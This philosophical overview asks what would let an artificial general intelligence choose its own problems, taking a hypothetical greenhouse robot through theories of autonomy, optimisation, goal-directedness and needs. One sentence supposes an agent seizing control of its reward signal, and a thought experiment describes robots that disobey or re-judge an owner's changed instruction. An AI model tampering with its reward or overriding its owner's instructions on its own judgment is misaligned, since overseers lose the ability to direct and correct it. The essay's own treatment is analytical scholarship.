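# Autonomy and Agency in Artificial General Intelligence: What Would Let a System Set Its Own Problems

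## What it means for an agent to set its own problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of the mental work people do, instead of one narrow kind. AI systems already carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, without supervision, but a person nearly always chooses the task. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have long disagreed about autonomy, including whether a general intelligence would have to choose its own tasks and what it would need in order to do so.

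People have disagreed about whether AGI requires autonomy for as long as the term has existed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation that needs it. Such a system need not have any aims. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, and there the description includes "autonomous self-control". Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties, which include solving problems but not choosing them. The philosopher Montemayor (2023), in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, does require autonomy, in that an AGI would have to learn and develop skills on its own, much as children do. *Definitional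 alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that people who apply competing definitions of AGI can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Calling a system an AGI therefore does not establish whether it chooses its own problems.

Solving a problem is different from deciding that it is worth solving. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) draws here on Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who distinguished well-structured problems, such as a system of equations, from ill-structured ones, which somebody has to formulate before anyone can try to solve them. Much of the difficulty of research lies in working out which problems deserve the effort and how to frame them. Problem selection is choosing which problem to work on, and it is separate from framing. If a ministry tells a laboratory to "do something about potato blight", the laboratory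 does all the framing but has not chosen the topic.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) treats that choice as cognitive work in its own right and as a judgment of value. Its example is the current "AI scientist", a system that automates research and ranks hypotheses, but within a goal that someone has given it. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that only human beings find their ultimate goals by seeking out problems, while AI solves problems within a framework of human goals. That claim is disputed, so it cannot serve as a definition.

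### Agents, goals and a greenhouse

A hypothetical robot runs a commercial greenhouse. It has cameras, an arm on a wheeled base, control over the vents, lamps and irrigation, and an account with a garden supplier. Its owner has told it to maximise tomato yield, measured in kilograms of ripe fruit per season.

The robot is an agent, meaning a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Whether agency requires more is contested, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the field has no standard definition. They instead grade systems along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also prefer a profile to a yes-or-no test. Their seven capacities are representing the environment and one's own options, having goals, attaching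 expected values to behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this more or less without outside control. On their account, even a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle counts as an agent, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, but a grain of sand in a current does not, even if it traces the same path as the larva.

A goal is an outcome towards which an agent directs its behaviour. Agents pursue a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps them reach another goal. The greenhouse robot's final goal is yield, and killing whitefly is instrumental, so the robot would leave whitefly alone if they turned out to be harmless to tomatoes. In artificial agents, a utility function usually represents the final goal by assigning a value to every possible outcome, and the outcome with the highest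 value is implicitly the agent's goal. The robot's utility function values a season by the weight of its harvest.

An engineer might have built the robot by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. The robot would train over thousands of simulated seasons and be rewarded by the kilogram. Or the engineer might have started from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue text, and connected it to tools and a memory so that it could act over many steps. The owner could then state the goal of this language model agent in an English sentence.

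The companies that sell language model agents assume, in describing them, that someone else sets the task. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which the model directs its own processes and keeps control over how it accomplishes tasks. Neither definition includes control over which tasks the system takes on.

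### Senses of autonomy

These companies offer operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a given task without human guidance, which is what "autonomy" usually means in AI and robotics. A system's degree of autonomy depends partly on its owner's wishes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. The tomato grower could require the robot to ask before every watering, however good its judgment, or let a much simpler machine run unattended if it only had to open a vent at 28 degrees.

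Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds this usage "oddly weak". A self-driving car chooses its own manoeuvres in traffic that nobody foresaw, but its designers set its purpose, which is to get from one place to another safely and efficiently. Philosophers since Kant have generally used autonomy to mean giving oneself the law, or deciding one's own goal or principle of action. Totschnig calls this stronger sense full autonomy. An agent would have it if it decided by itself to devote its efforts to knowledge or justice, but not if it had a predetermined goal that it could never alter, however cleverly it acted.

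How long a model can work unaided is a poor guide to whether it is fully autonomous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures "time horizons", the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes unaided at a given success rate. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) points out that this captures only what a system can do after someone has told it to act. He proposes a complementary test of whether a system still does anything that stems from its own internal state when every prompt, schedule and outside event is removed. Three agents built for tasks, including Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 2.3 to 2.4 out of 5 for self-direction while working and 0.6 to 1.9 when idle, with the idle scores due entirely to schedules. The comparison deserves little weight because the only system that passed was a companion program that Presgraves built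 and rated himself, with no second rater, and the other systems' scores rest mainly on public documentation.

The idea behind it is better than the data, but it concerns who starts an activity, not who chose the goal. The greenhouse robot would work every night of the year without a prompt, because yield can always go a little higher, but its goal would still come entirely from its owner.

Around 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist used the word in the post *autonomy* for another set of abilities: running for months or years, remembering what matters, revising beliefs, and keeping high-level goals steady across contexts. Keeping a goal is part of autonomy in this sense, whereas Totschnig holds that a system unable to give up a goal is not autonomous. Whether AI is "becoming autonomous" therefore depends on which sense is meant, and progress on one could even count against the other.

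There is a middle position between operational and full autonomy. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) argued that people regard a creature as intelligent more for its autonomy than for its skill at solving problems. They held that an autonomous system needs the right kinds of goals and the ability to select among them, but doesn't need to create new ones. If the owner lets the robot choose each spring between yield, low energy use and saving rare seed, the robot may already be autonomous on this view. Totschnig objects to a similar model by other researchers, in which an agent sets its own agenda but a fixed ordering of preferences determines what goes on it. In Totschnig's view, that ordering is the agent's real final goal, and everything on the agenda is subordinate to it.

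Biologists and researchers in artificial life (who build artificial systems with features of living ones) also speak of autonomy, by which they mean self-maintenance. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler summarises the version associated with the biologist Francisco Varela, in which a system is autonomous if it is a network of processes that produces and maintains the boundary that makes it one thing, and so determines which disturbances it can survive. Wheeler notes that the link between this technical sense and the ethical one still needs working out. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) call self-maintenance constitutive autonomy, to distinguish it from behavioural autonomy. They argue that people who think in behavioural terms tend to play down the difference between robots and organisms, while those who think in constitutive terms tend to treat it as absolute.

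A tomato plant in a greenhouse grows its own skin, seals a cut stem and builds its tissues from air, water, minerals and light, but it can't carry out tasks for people. A robot can run the greenhouse for a whole season, but a technician has to replace its bearings. The robot looks after itself in a way when it drives to its charging dock, but it does so because a flat battery would reduce the tomato harvest.

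### Autonomous from whom, and in what respect

Much of this confusion comes from treating autonomy as a single property that a system has or lacks. In "Autonomy for AGI", a short commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that autonomy is instead a relation. An agent is autonomous from something, and with regard to some things but not others. Like "the robot is taller", "the robot is autonomous" is incomplete without saying what the robot is autonomous from and in what respects.

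An agent can be autonomous from its physical environment, meaning that it does more than respond automatically to stimuli as a thermostat does. It can also be autonomous from other agents who are able to influence, control or exploit it. Castelfranchi singled out delegation as a special case, in which an artificial agent has latitude while acting on behalf of a user or a boss. An agent may be autonomous in some respects but not others, such as particular skills, planning, perception, permission to act, and access to a resource. The greenhouse robot plans without its owner but depends on the power company for electricity. Ecobot, a robot that Antonio Chella describes in the same collection, is nearly the reverse. It searches its surroundings for dead insects and turns them into energy, so it is autonomous in getting fuel, but that does not establish who decided what it is for.

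Castelfranchi identified two kinds of autonomy as crucial. Goal autonomy means that the system acts on its own motives and doesn't just choose when and how to carry out orders. Autonomy in believing means having independent sources of information and being able to resist bad information and suggestions. The two interact, because if everything the robot knows about plant disease comes from a pesticide seller's database, the seller can steer its spraying without changing its goal. Much earlier, in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), Castelfranchi had similarly distinguished executive from motivational autonomy.

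Autonomy also comes in degrees, as Müller (2012) stressed in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*. Wheeler borrows three criteria for grading it from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: how far an agent's own history has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from external design, and how far the agent can reflect on and change them. Wheeler thinks these criteria are useful but incomplete, because a fully autonomous agent must also arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience.

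A goal can be one's own even if it has outside causes. People get their ambitions from genes, parents and schools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces. This definition rules out some outside influences but not all. Similarly, a person can control an action without controlling everything that affects it. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the example of a footballer who scores from a free kick by allowing for the wind.

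### What the robot would need

To choose its own subgoals, the greenhouse robot needs a model of how the greenhouse works, a way to predict how each course of action would affect the harvest, and the ability to change its plan when a prediction fails. Suppose fewer flowers turn into fruit in the north bay. The robot inspects them, finds the air so humid that the pollen sticks, and decides to run the fans at dawn. Nobody told it to use the fans, but it runs them only to grow tomatoes and would switch them off if humidity proved irrelevant. AI systems can already do this kind of thing. Chai and Railton write that people mostly specify the goals of today's agents, and that the systems' own freedom extends to forming subgoals and carrying out plans.

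Taking up a new problem that nobody posed is harder to define. Suppose the robot notices that the bumblebees in the greenhouse die off every August. The harvest does not suffer, because the robot pollinates the flowers with a vibrating wand, and the owner has never asked about bees. The robot begins to investigate anyway. To do this, it has to recognize the deaths as a problem by some standard other than yield. It also needs a reason to spend time and electricity on the bees instead of the tomatoes, and it has to turn a vague anomaly into a question it can work on.

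Two ordinary explanations would weaken the story as an example of a system setting its own problem. The robot may predict that whatever is killing the bees will eventually reduce its fruit harvest, which would make the investigation one more subgoal. Or an engineer may have added a bonus for learning new things. The robot would then have two goals from outside instead of one, and people disagree about whether the problems it finds while pursuing the second are its own.

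The robot cares about tomatoes only in the sense that it ranks its options by yield. A software fault or a new instruction from the owner could make it stop, but neither would be autonomy. To stop autonomously, the robot would have to represent its final goal as something open to assessment, find a ground for rejecting it, and be able to change what actually steers its behaviour. It is hard to see what that ground could be, because giving up yield looks like a mistake by the standard of yield, and any other standard must itself have come from somewhere. The AI researcher Pei Wang, another contributor to the volume that Duch and colleagues edited, doubted that everything in a system could be open to revision. He held that however autonomous a system is, it needs "an invariant core". Still, Chai and Railton point out that agents in the natural world, including people, form and modify their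 end goals, so agency as such does not require a goal fixed from outside.

An agent can have one of these abilities without the other. A robot might take an interest in the bees and stay devoted to tomatoes, or lose interest in tomatoes and find no new interest.

### The question and the candidate answers

There are five main views on what an agent needs, beyond skill at solving problems, to choose its own problems, and some people hold more than one.

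- Needs: an agent's own problems arise from conditions that it must meet in order to keep functioning or do well, which is the core of Montemayor's account.
- Self-maintenance: only a system that keeps up the conditions of its own existence has anything at stake, and so only such a system has goals of its own.
- Attention: an agent sets its own problems through the capacity to select what is relevant to its needs or tasks and to inhibit the rest.
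- Problem generation: a mechanism that produces new problems and picks among them, such as a drive to explore whatever the agent cannot yet predict, is enough, whether or not the agent is alive or needs anything.
- Reflection on goals: an agent sets its own problems only if it can examine its final goals and change them, as Totschnig argues that a general AI may come to do.

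## How acting for oneself differs from optimising an objective

Suppose the greenhouse robot has to choose a night temperature between 12 and 20 degrees. These settings are its options. It has a model that predicts the season's harvest for each setting, and its objective is the predicted weight, which it uses to rank the options. It then searches for the best one. It might run the model on all nine whole-degree settings, or it might start at 15, test one degree either side, move to whichever is better, and repeat until neither neighbour beats the current setting. Its output is the best setting it found, say 17 degrees, and it sets the heating to that temperature.

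Optimisation means searching among options for one that scores as high as possible on an objective. The options might be every possible schedule of light, water and air for a whole season, too many for any computer to list, and the search might turn up schedules that no grower has thought of. In reinforcement learning, the options are whole ways of behaving. The training program does the searching, and the finished robot may only carry out what the search found, without any internal representation of the kilograms of crop it was trained to maximise.

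However good the search is, it never ranks the objective itself, so it doesn't settle whether kilograms are the right thing to pursue. People usually mean this when they say that an AI system "merely optimises". It is less obvious that humans do anything different.

### Reward across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) built a definition of intelligence on this picture. They collected definitions from psychologists, took the common thread to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined a numerical measure of that ability.

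In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Their first example is a game in which the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent eventually learns this and switches to guessing none or two.

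An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, added up with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the light of the same history.
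- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the value, the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of that environment, which halves with each extra bit.
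- Σ is the instruction to add up the results over all of E, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, collects a lot of reward in one complicated environment and very little elsewhere, so its total score is tiny. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected future reward, has the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general.

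The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The dispute matters because different weights would rank agents differently.

The reward also comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because building a goal into an agent would limit it to that goal, while telling it the goal would require it to understand language. They borrowed the method of animal trainers, who reward whatever behaviour they want. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always maximises reward, but flexible in the broad sense that anything might trigger the reward. In both senses, the environment determines what earns reward. If the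 greenhouse robot is rewarded for tomatoes, its investigation of the dying bumblebees adds nothing to its score, however good the science. Legg and Hutter allowed that something might be intelligent without having any objective, but set the possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

In the formula, "outside" means outside the rule that picks actions, which need not mean outside the body. A scale inside the robot's casing that weighs the fruit would belong to the environment, and so would an animal's hunger, if someone described the animal this way. The formula therefore gives no reason to think that machines have foreign goals while animals have their own. It supports only the narrower conclusion that an agent of this type takes reward as given. The agent can learn what brings reward, but none of its actions amounts to rejecting reward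 as a standard. Even if it seized control of the reward signal and turned it up to the maximum, it would only be getting more of the same quantity.

### Equal performance, different motives

Montemayor thinks that optimisation, however general, leaves out what makes an agent intelligent. People reorganise their goals, often out of curiosity, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one set of preferences, and "they never just meet fixed goals optimally". They are moved by what they find salient, meaning what stands out to them as important. An optimiser works on the problem it is given and has no stake in whether that problem is the important one.

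Montemayor marks this difference with two terms from logic, extension and intension. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same extension if every animal that has one organ also has the other, but they differ in intension, or roughly in meaning. Extensionally equivalent intelligence is AI that performs at least as reliably as people on one task or on all of them. Intensionally equivalent intelligence also performs the tasks for the kind of reason a person has, because it is motivated to attend to some things and ignore others to satisfy its own needs. Two systems could have the same success rate even if only one of them is intensionally equivalent. In 2023 Montemayor judged that all existing AI was extensionally equivalent at best.

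On this account, the distinction matters in practice because an optimiser can find an excellent solution to an irrelevant problem and still look successful from the outside. The distinction also affects trust, since people rely on a refrigerator to stay cold but trust a teacher to notice which problem a student actually has. An extensionally equivalent gardener would raise the tomato yield and carry on while the bees died, whereas an intensionally equivalent one might stop to look at the bees because they mattered to it.

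Someone who thinks that all intelligence is optimisation could reply that salience can be a score like any other, and that the second gardener turned to the bees because they scored highest at that moment. Montemayor's distinction allows for two systems that do the same things, so the difference has to lie in why the gardener acts rather than in what the gardener does.

### Reasons and guidance

Philosophers of action have long tried to explain how a movement an agent makes differs from one that happens to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional answer is that actions are the effects of desires, volitions or acts of will.

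*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) gives this answer its modern form. In an example from the opening essay, first published in 1963, Davidson flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, warns a prowler that someone is home. These all describe a single act. Davidson has a reason for the act under the description "flipping the switch", because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it, but he has no such reason under the description "warning the prowler". A reason of this kind consists of a "pro attitude", such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that the action fits it.

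Davidson then argued that the reason must also cause the action. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The greenhouse owner may have wanted fresh air all morning, but if she walks out to the greenhouse when an alarm rings, the alarm may be why she went. Both reasons fit her action equally well, but on Davidson's account, she acted for the one that caused it.

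The robot comes close to meeting these conditions. It ranks outcomes by yield, which is something like a pro attitude. It predicts that running the fans at dawn will raise the yield, which is something like a belief, and together these two states start the fans. Davidson did not ask where a pro attitude comes from, and his examples include economic prejudices, social conventions and a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. If the robot's states count as attitudes and beliefs, it acts for a reason even though its owner supplied the goal. Whether they count is disputed. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) describes an objection, associated with the philosopher John Searle, that a system without understanding cannot have reasons.

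Davidson himself raised a well-known difficulty for causal theories like his. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't let go intentionally. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that the climber lacks control and that causal theorists have failed to repair their theory to exclude such cases. Di Nucci prefers Harry Frankfurt's account in "The Problem of Action" (1978).

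For Frankfurt, an agent acts when it guides its movements as they happen, whatever led up to them. His example is a driver who lets a car coast downhill, happy with its speed and direction. The driver never touches the controls but is ready and able to step in, so the coasting is under the driver's guidance. Guidance also differs from mere self-correction. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, which serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the eye guides this movement, not the person. Frankfurt thought the same contrast holds for spiders, so he did not think guidance depended on reflection or any other specially human faculty.

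The robot's behaviour is purposive in Frankfurt's sense because it reopens a vent that the wind has blown shut. It is harder to say whether the robot guides the vent or whether something in the robot does, as a mechanism in a person controls the pupil. With humans, there is already a person to contrast with the mechanism, but with AI we first have to know whether there is an agent at all. Wong calls this the problem of agenthood and separates it from the problem of action, which is whether an agent's movement counts as its own action. He argues that philosophers could ignore the problem of agenthood only because they wrote about healthy adult humans.

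Neither account draws the line that Montemayor needs. A cashier who works the till as the manager has told her to acts for reasons, and she guides her own hands. She acts, although somebody else chose what she is working on. If optimisers act, they may act in the way that she does, and if they don't, it won't be because someone else set the objective. (Frankfurt's other well-known idea, that people have desires about their own desires, bears more directly on whether a goal is one's own.)

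### Getting there by not trying to

Montemayor also argues from AI research that pursuing an objective can be a bad way to reach it. The evidence comes from a 2008 paper by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They used an evolutionary algorithm to breed small neural networks, each of which steered a simulated wheeled robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. After each trial the algorithm scored the networks, kept the better ones and made altered copies of them.

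Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring. In one set of runs, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. In the other, it scored higher the greater the average distance between its robot's finishing point and the nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present. This second score, which measured novelty, did not depend on where the goal was.

Both methods solved a maze of medium difficulty, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the direct method about 56,000. The harder maze had a dead end close to the goal, and the only route to the goal led away from it at first. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, and the direct method in 3.

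When robots were scored on their distance to the goal, a robot stuck in the dead end outscored one that had started along the true route, because it was closer to the goal in a straight line. The algorithm therefore kept breeding robots that drove into the same wall. Under novelty scoring, the dead end soon filled up with earlier finishing points, so robots had to finish further along the corridors to score well. A grower who always keeps whichever arrangement gave the most fruit last year can get stuck in a similar way, because they will never give up a season's crop to replace exhausted soil.

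Novelty search optimises too. In each generation, it ranks the candidates by a novelty score and favours those that score highest. Lehman and Stanley chose that score, counted a robot's behaviour as new if it finished in a new place, and ended a run when a robot reached the goal. The maze's outer wall also helped, because it limited the places where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley later opened the wall, novelty search rarely solved the maze, because robots could keep finishing in new places outside it.

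Novelty is an unusual objective because it specifies no state to aim for, and a finishing point that scores high early in a run scores low later. This explains the result of the maze experiments. But the score still comes from outside the robots, and they cannot reject it, so the experiments do not provide an example of an agent that has stopped optimising. They show that closeness to a goal can be a poor guide to reaching it. They also lend some support to Montemayor's suspicion of systems that fix on a given problem, and they encouraged later programs, such as POET, that invent obstacle courses as well as solving them.

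### Coherent choices and utility functions

A theorem from economics makes such an agent even harder to find. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved it in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). It concerns someone who chooses between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and whose preferences meet four conditions. First, the person can compare any two lotteries, and may be indifferent between them. Second, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Third, if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Fourth, if they prefer A to B, they still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third lottery.

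Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that, for anyone who meets these conditions, some function *u* assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of *u*. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A gardener might like roses best, then beans, then bare soil. We can give roses the value 1 and bare soil the value 0. If she is indifferent between beans for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of roses and a 30 per cent chance of bare soil, then beans have the value 0.7. She will therefore choose beans over a coin toss between roses and bare soil, which is worth only 0.5, even though she may never have thought about any of these numbers.

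The theorem derives utilities from preferences and leaves open what produces the preferences. A woman who gardens for love and turns to whatever strikes her as important has a utility function if her choices are consistent. So does a robot that stores a harvest figure in memory and searches for ways to raise it. An observer with only a record of their choices can describe both as maximising something. Montemayor's two kinds of intelligence would therefore look the same in such a record, as the word "extensional" implies.

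Montemayor could object that real people break the conditions because they keep changing their minds. If the gardener prefers roses to beans in May and beans to roses in June, no single ranking of crops fits both months. But a utility function fits again if the outcomes are described more finely, as roses-in-May and beans-in-June. Finer descriptions can make a function fit any behaviour. If a function assigns 1 to the exact series of movements a thing makes and 0 to every other series, even a falling stone maximises it perfectly.

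If any behaviour can be described as maximising some function, the description has no content. It therefore gives no reason to dismiss AI on the ground that it maximises a function while people do not, and calling people maximisers too does not strengthen the case for AI. Inconsistent preferences are not a sign of autonomy either, since a robot might prefer beans to roses, roses to nettles and nettles to beans because its memory is faulty.

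### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) try to define pursuing a goal in a way that excludes things like stones. They start from Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, quantifies how much ascribing a goal improves those predictions.

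Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To find out how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to cheese, one first assumes a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The next step is to build a model mouse for every level of skill at getting cheese, from hopeless to perfect. Each model is as random as it can be, given its level of skill, so that it contains no assumptions beyond the goal ("entropy" is a measure of randomness). Then one picks the model that best predicts the real mouse and compares it with a prediction by coin toss. For a single decision the formula is

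$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi'(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where U is the utility function, π is the mouse's actual behaviour, π′ is one of the models, D is the move that the mouse makes, S is what it sees, and *n* is the number of moves open to it. The letter 𝔼 stands for the average over what the mouse really does.

The best model goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log ½, or about −0.69, for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

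MacDermott and colleagues can exclude the stone because they measure goal-directedness with respect to chosen features of the world, such as where the cheese ends up, and can leave out the system's own movements. The score therefore depends heavily on which features the observer chooses. Any system that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model by the text it produces would tell us little. If the observer leaves out what the system is actually pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low.

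They also tested the measure on a simulated agent in a 4-by-10 grid, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. The more random they made the agent's behaviour, the lower it scored. When they kept the behaviour optimal but enlarged the target from one square to several, the score for reaching the target also fell, because many ways of behaving now did well and reaching the target was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The measure is best read as the strength of the evidence that something is steering towards a given result.

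The measure of goal-directedness proposed by MacDermott and colleagues does not show whether a system is pursuing its own goal or someone else's. The calculation uses only the system's behaviour, its surroundings and a candidate utility function, not how the system came to behave as it does. A laboratory mouse trained with electric shocks and a hungry mouse in a barn both score 0.69 if they always go to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some agents receive an instruction as part of their input, and that an observer has to count the instruction among the target features to see how goal-directed these agents are. A perfectly obedient machine can therefore get the maximum score.

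One proven result blurs the line between final and instrumental goals. If a robot's watering affects the tomato harvest only through soil moisture, the robot must score at least as high for controlling moisture as for producing tomatoes, even if it has no interest in moisture itself.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further. It finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition by MacDermott and colleagues, and in attempts to find goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too strong, but the measurement does depend on the observer's list of features. The choice of features does not affect where an objective came from, such as the owner's instruction to the robot to maximise tomato yield.

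### Where the objective comes from, and whether the agent can question it

Acting for oneself therefore still differs from optimising an objective, but in fewer ways. A system can search, act for reasons, correct its course and score highly for goal-directedness while someone else supplies the goal. The remaining differences are where the objective came from and whether the system can question it.

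Where an objective came from does not by itself settle whether a system acts for itself, since people also get their ambitions from somewhere. The ability to question the objective matters more, though changing an objective or disobeying an order can be mistaken for it. Suppose an owner tells three tomato-growing robots to grow nettles instead. The first takes its objective from the latest instruction and plants nettles at once. The second carries on with tomatoes because an engineer has wired that objective in permanently, so it disobeys without questioning anything. The third considers what the tomatoes were for and whether nettles would serve that purpose or a better one, and it might end up growing either crop, or neither. An economist could write down a utility function for each robot, but the robots differ in what can change their ranking of outcomes. A new instruction can change the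 first robot's ranking, nothing can change the second's, and the third can change its own by judging whether it is a good one.

An experimenter might not be able to tell the robots apart from a log of a single season, but could learn more by changing the instruction, or the reasons behind it, and watching what followed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate a system's true goals from ones that happen to fit its behaviour, and that understanding its algorithm would also help. The third robot may still be optimising at a deeper level, by whatever standard it used to compare tomatoes with nettles, and the same two questions would then apply to that standard.

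Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, holds that AI has already moved from optimising objectives that others specify to representing, evaluating and revising its own. The paper is theoretical, and part of its support comes from language model agents that write comments on their failed attempts and then try again. These agents change their plans, but the task and the test of success stay the same. The greenhouse robot did the same when it found the pollen sticking and began to run its fans at dawn.

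## Needs as the source of goals

The greenhouse robot's owner can change its goal by giving it a new instruction, but she can't remove its need for electricity that way. An agent's needs don't depend on what it or anyone else wants. Goals that came from those needs would have a source other than someone else's instructions.

In Montemayor's theory of intelligence, an agent is intelligent only if it satisfies its needs through its own abilities, without relying on luck or outside control. A hospital patient on a drip needs food, but the nurses solve that problem. The theory also explains how a problem can exist without anyone posing it. Montemayor counts the problems an agent must solve to maintain its well-being among its needs, so an animal that runs short of water already has a problem to solve.

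### Needs, desires and rewards

What an agent needs can differ from what it desires. A sailor with scurvy, for example, needs vitamin C but may want only rum. Reward differs from both, because either a reward or a met need can occur without the other.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses an older experiment showing that thirsty animals' need for water depended on how much was in the body, while the reward depended on tasting it. The experimenters taught the animals to press a green key for a drink, then disconnected that key and added a yellow one. In one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. In the other, a tube carried the same amount straight to the stomach. The first group switched to the yellow key and pressed it until they had drunk enough. The second group did not switch,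 although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. In further tests, the animals stopped pressing once they had received a certain total amount of water, whichever way it reached the stomach.

Saccharin has the opposite effect. Animals will work for it although it contains no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the sweet taste leads them to overestimate how much it will feed them. A robot could make a similar mistake. If its battery gauge stuck at "full", it would keep pruning the tomato plants until its battery ran out, because nothing would prompt it to recharge.

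### Montemayor's four kinds of need

Montemayor divides needs into representational, biological, emotional and rational ones. Representational needs come first because an agent has to represent its surroundings accurately to act on them. An animal has to work out where the food is, what is moving and where it is heading. Montemayor contrasts this with an example from the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who asked Google in 2019 or earlier when the first bridge was built. The top result described an iron bridge of 1779, which was thousands of years too late. Montemayor attributes the error to the program having no need of its own to get bridges right. But a search engine that gave the correct date would have no such need either, so the error is weak evidence for this explanation.

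Biological needs are the conditions for keeping an organism healthy, and they create problems such as finding food and shelter. Emotional needs guide an agent's social life and underlie its care for others, so another creature's trouble can become a problem for the agent. Rational needs arise because agents have to give one another reasons for what they do, as consistently as they can. Someone has a problem of this kind when they notice that two of their beliefs conflict, or when they can't justify a decision to a colleague.

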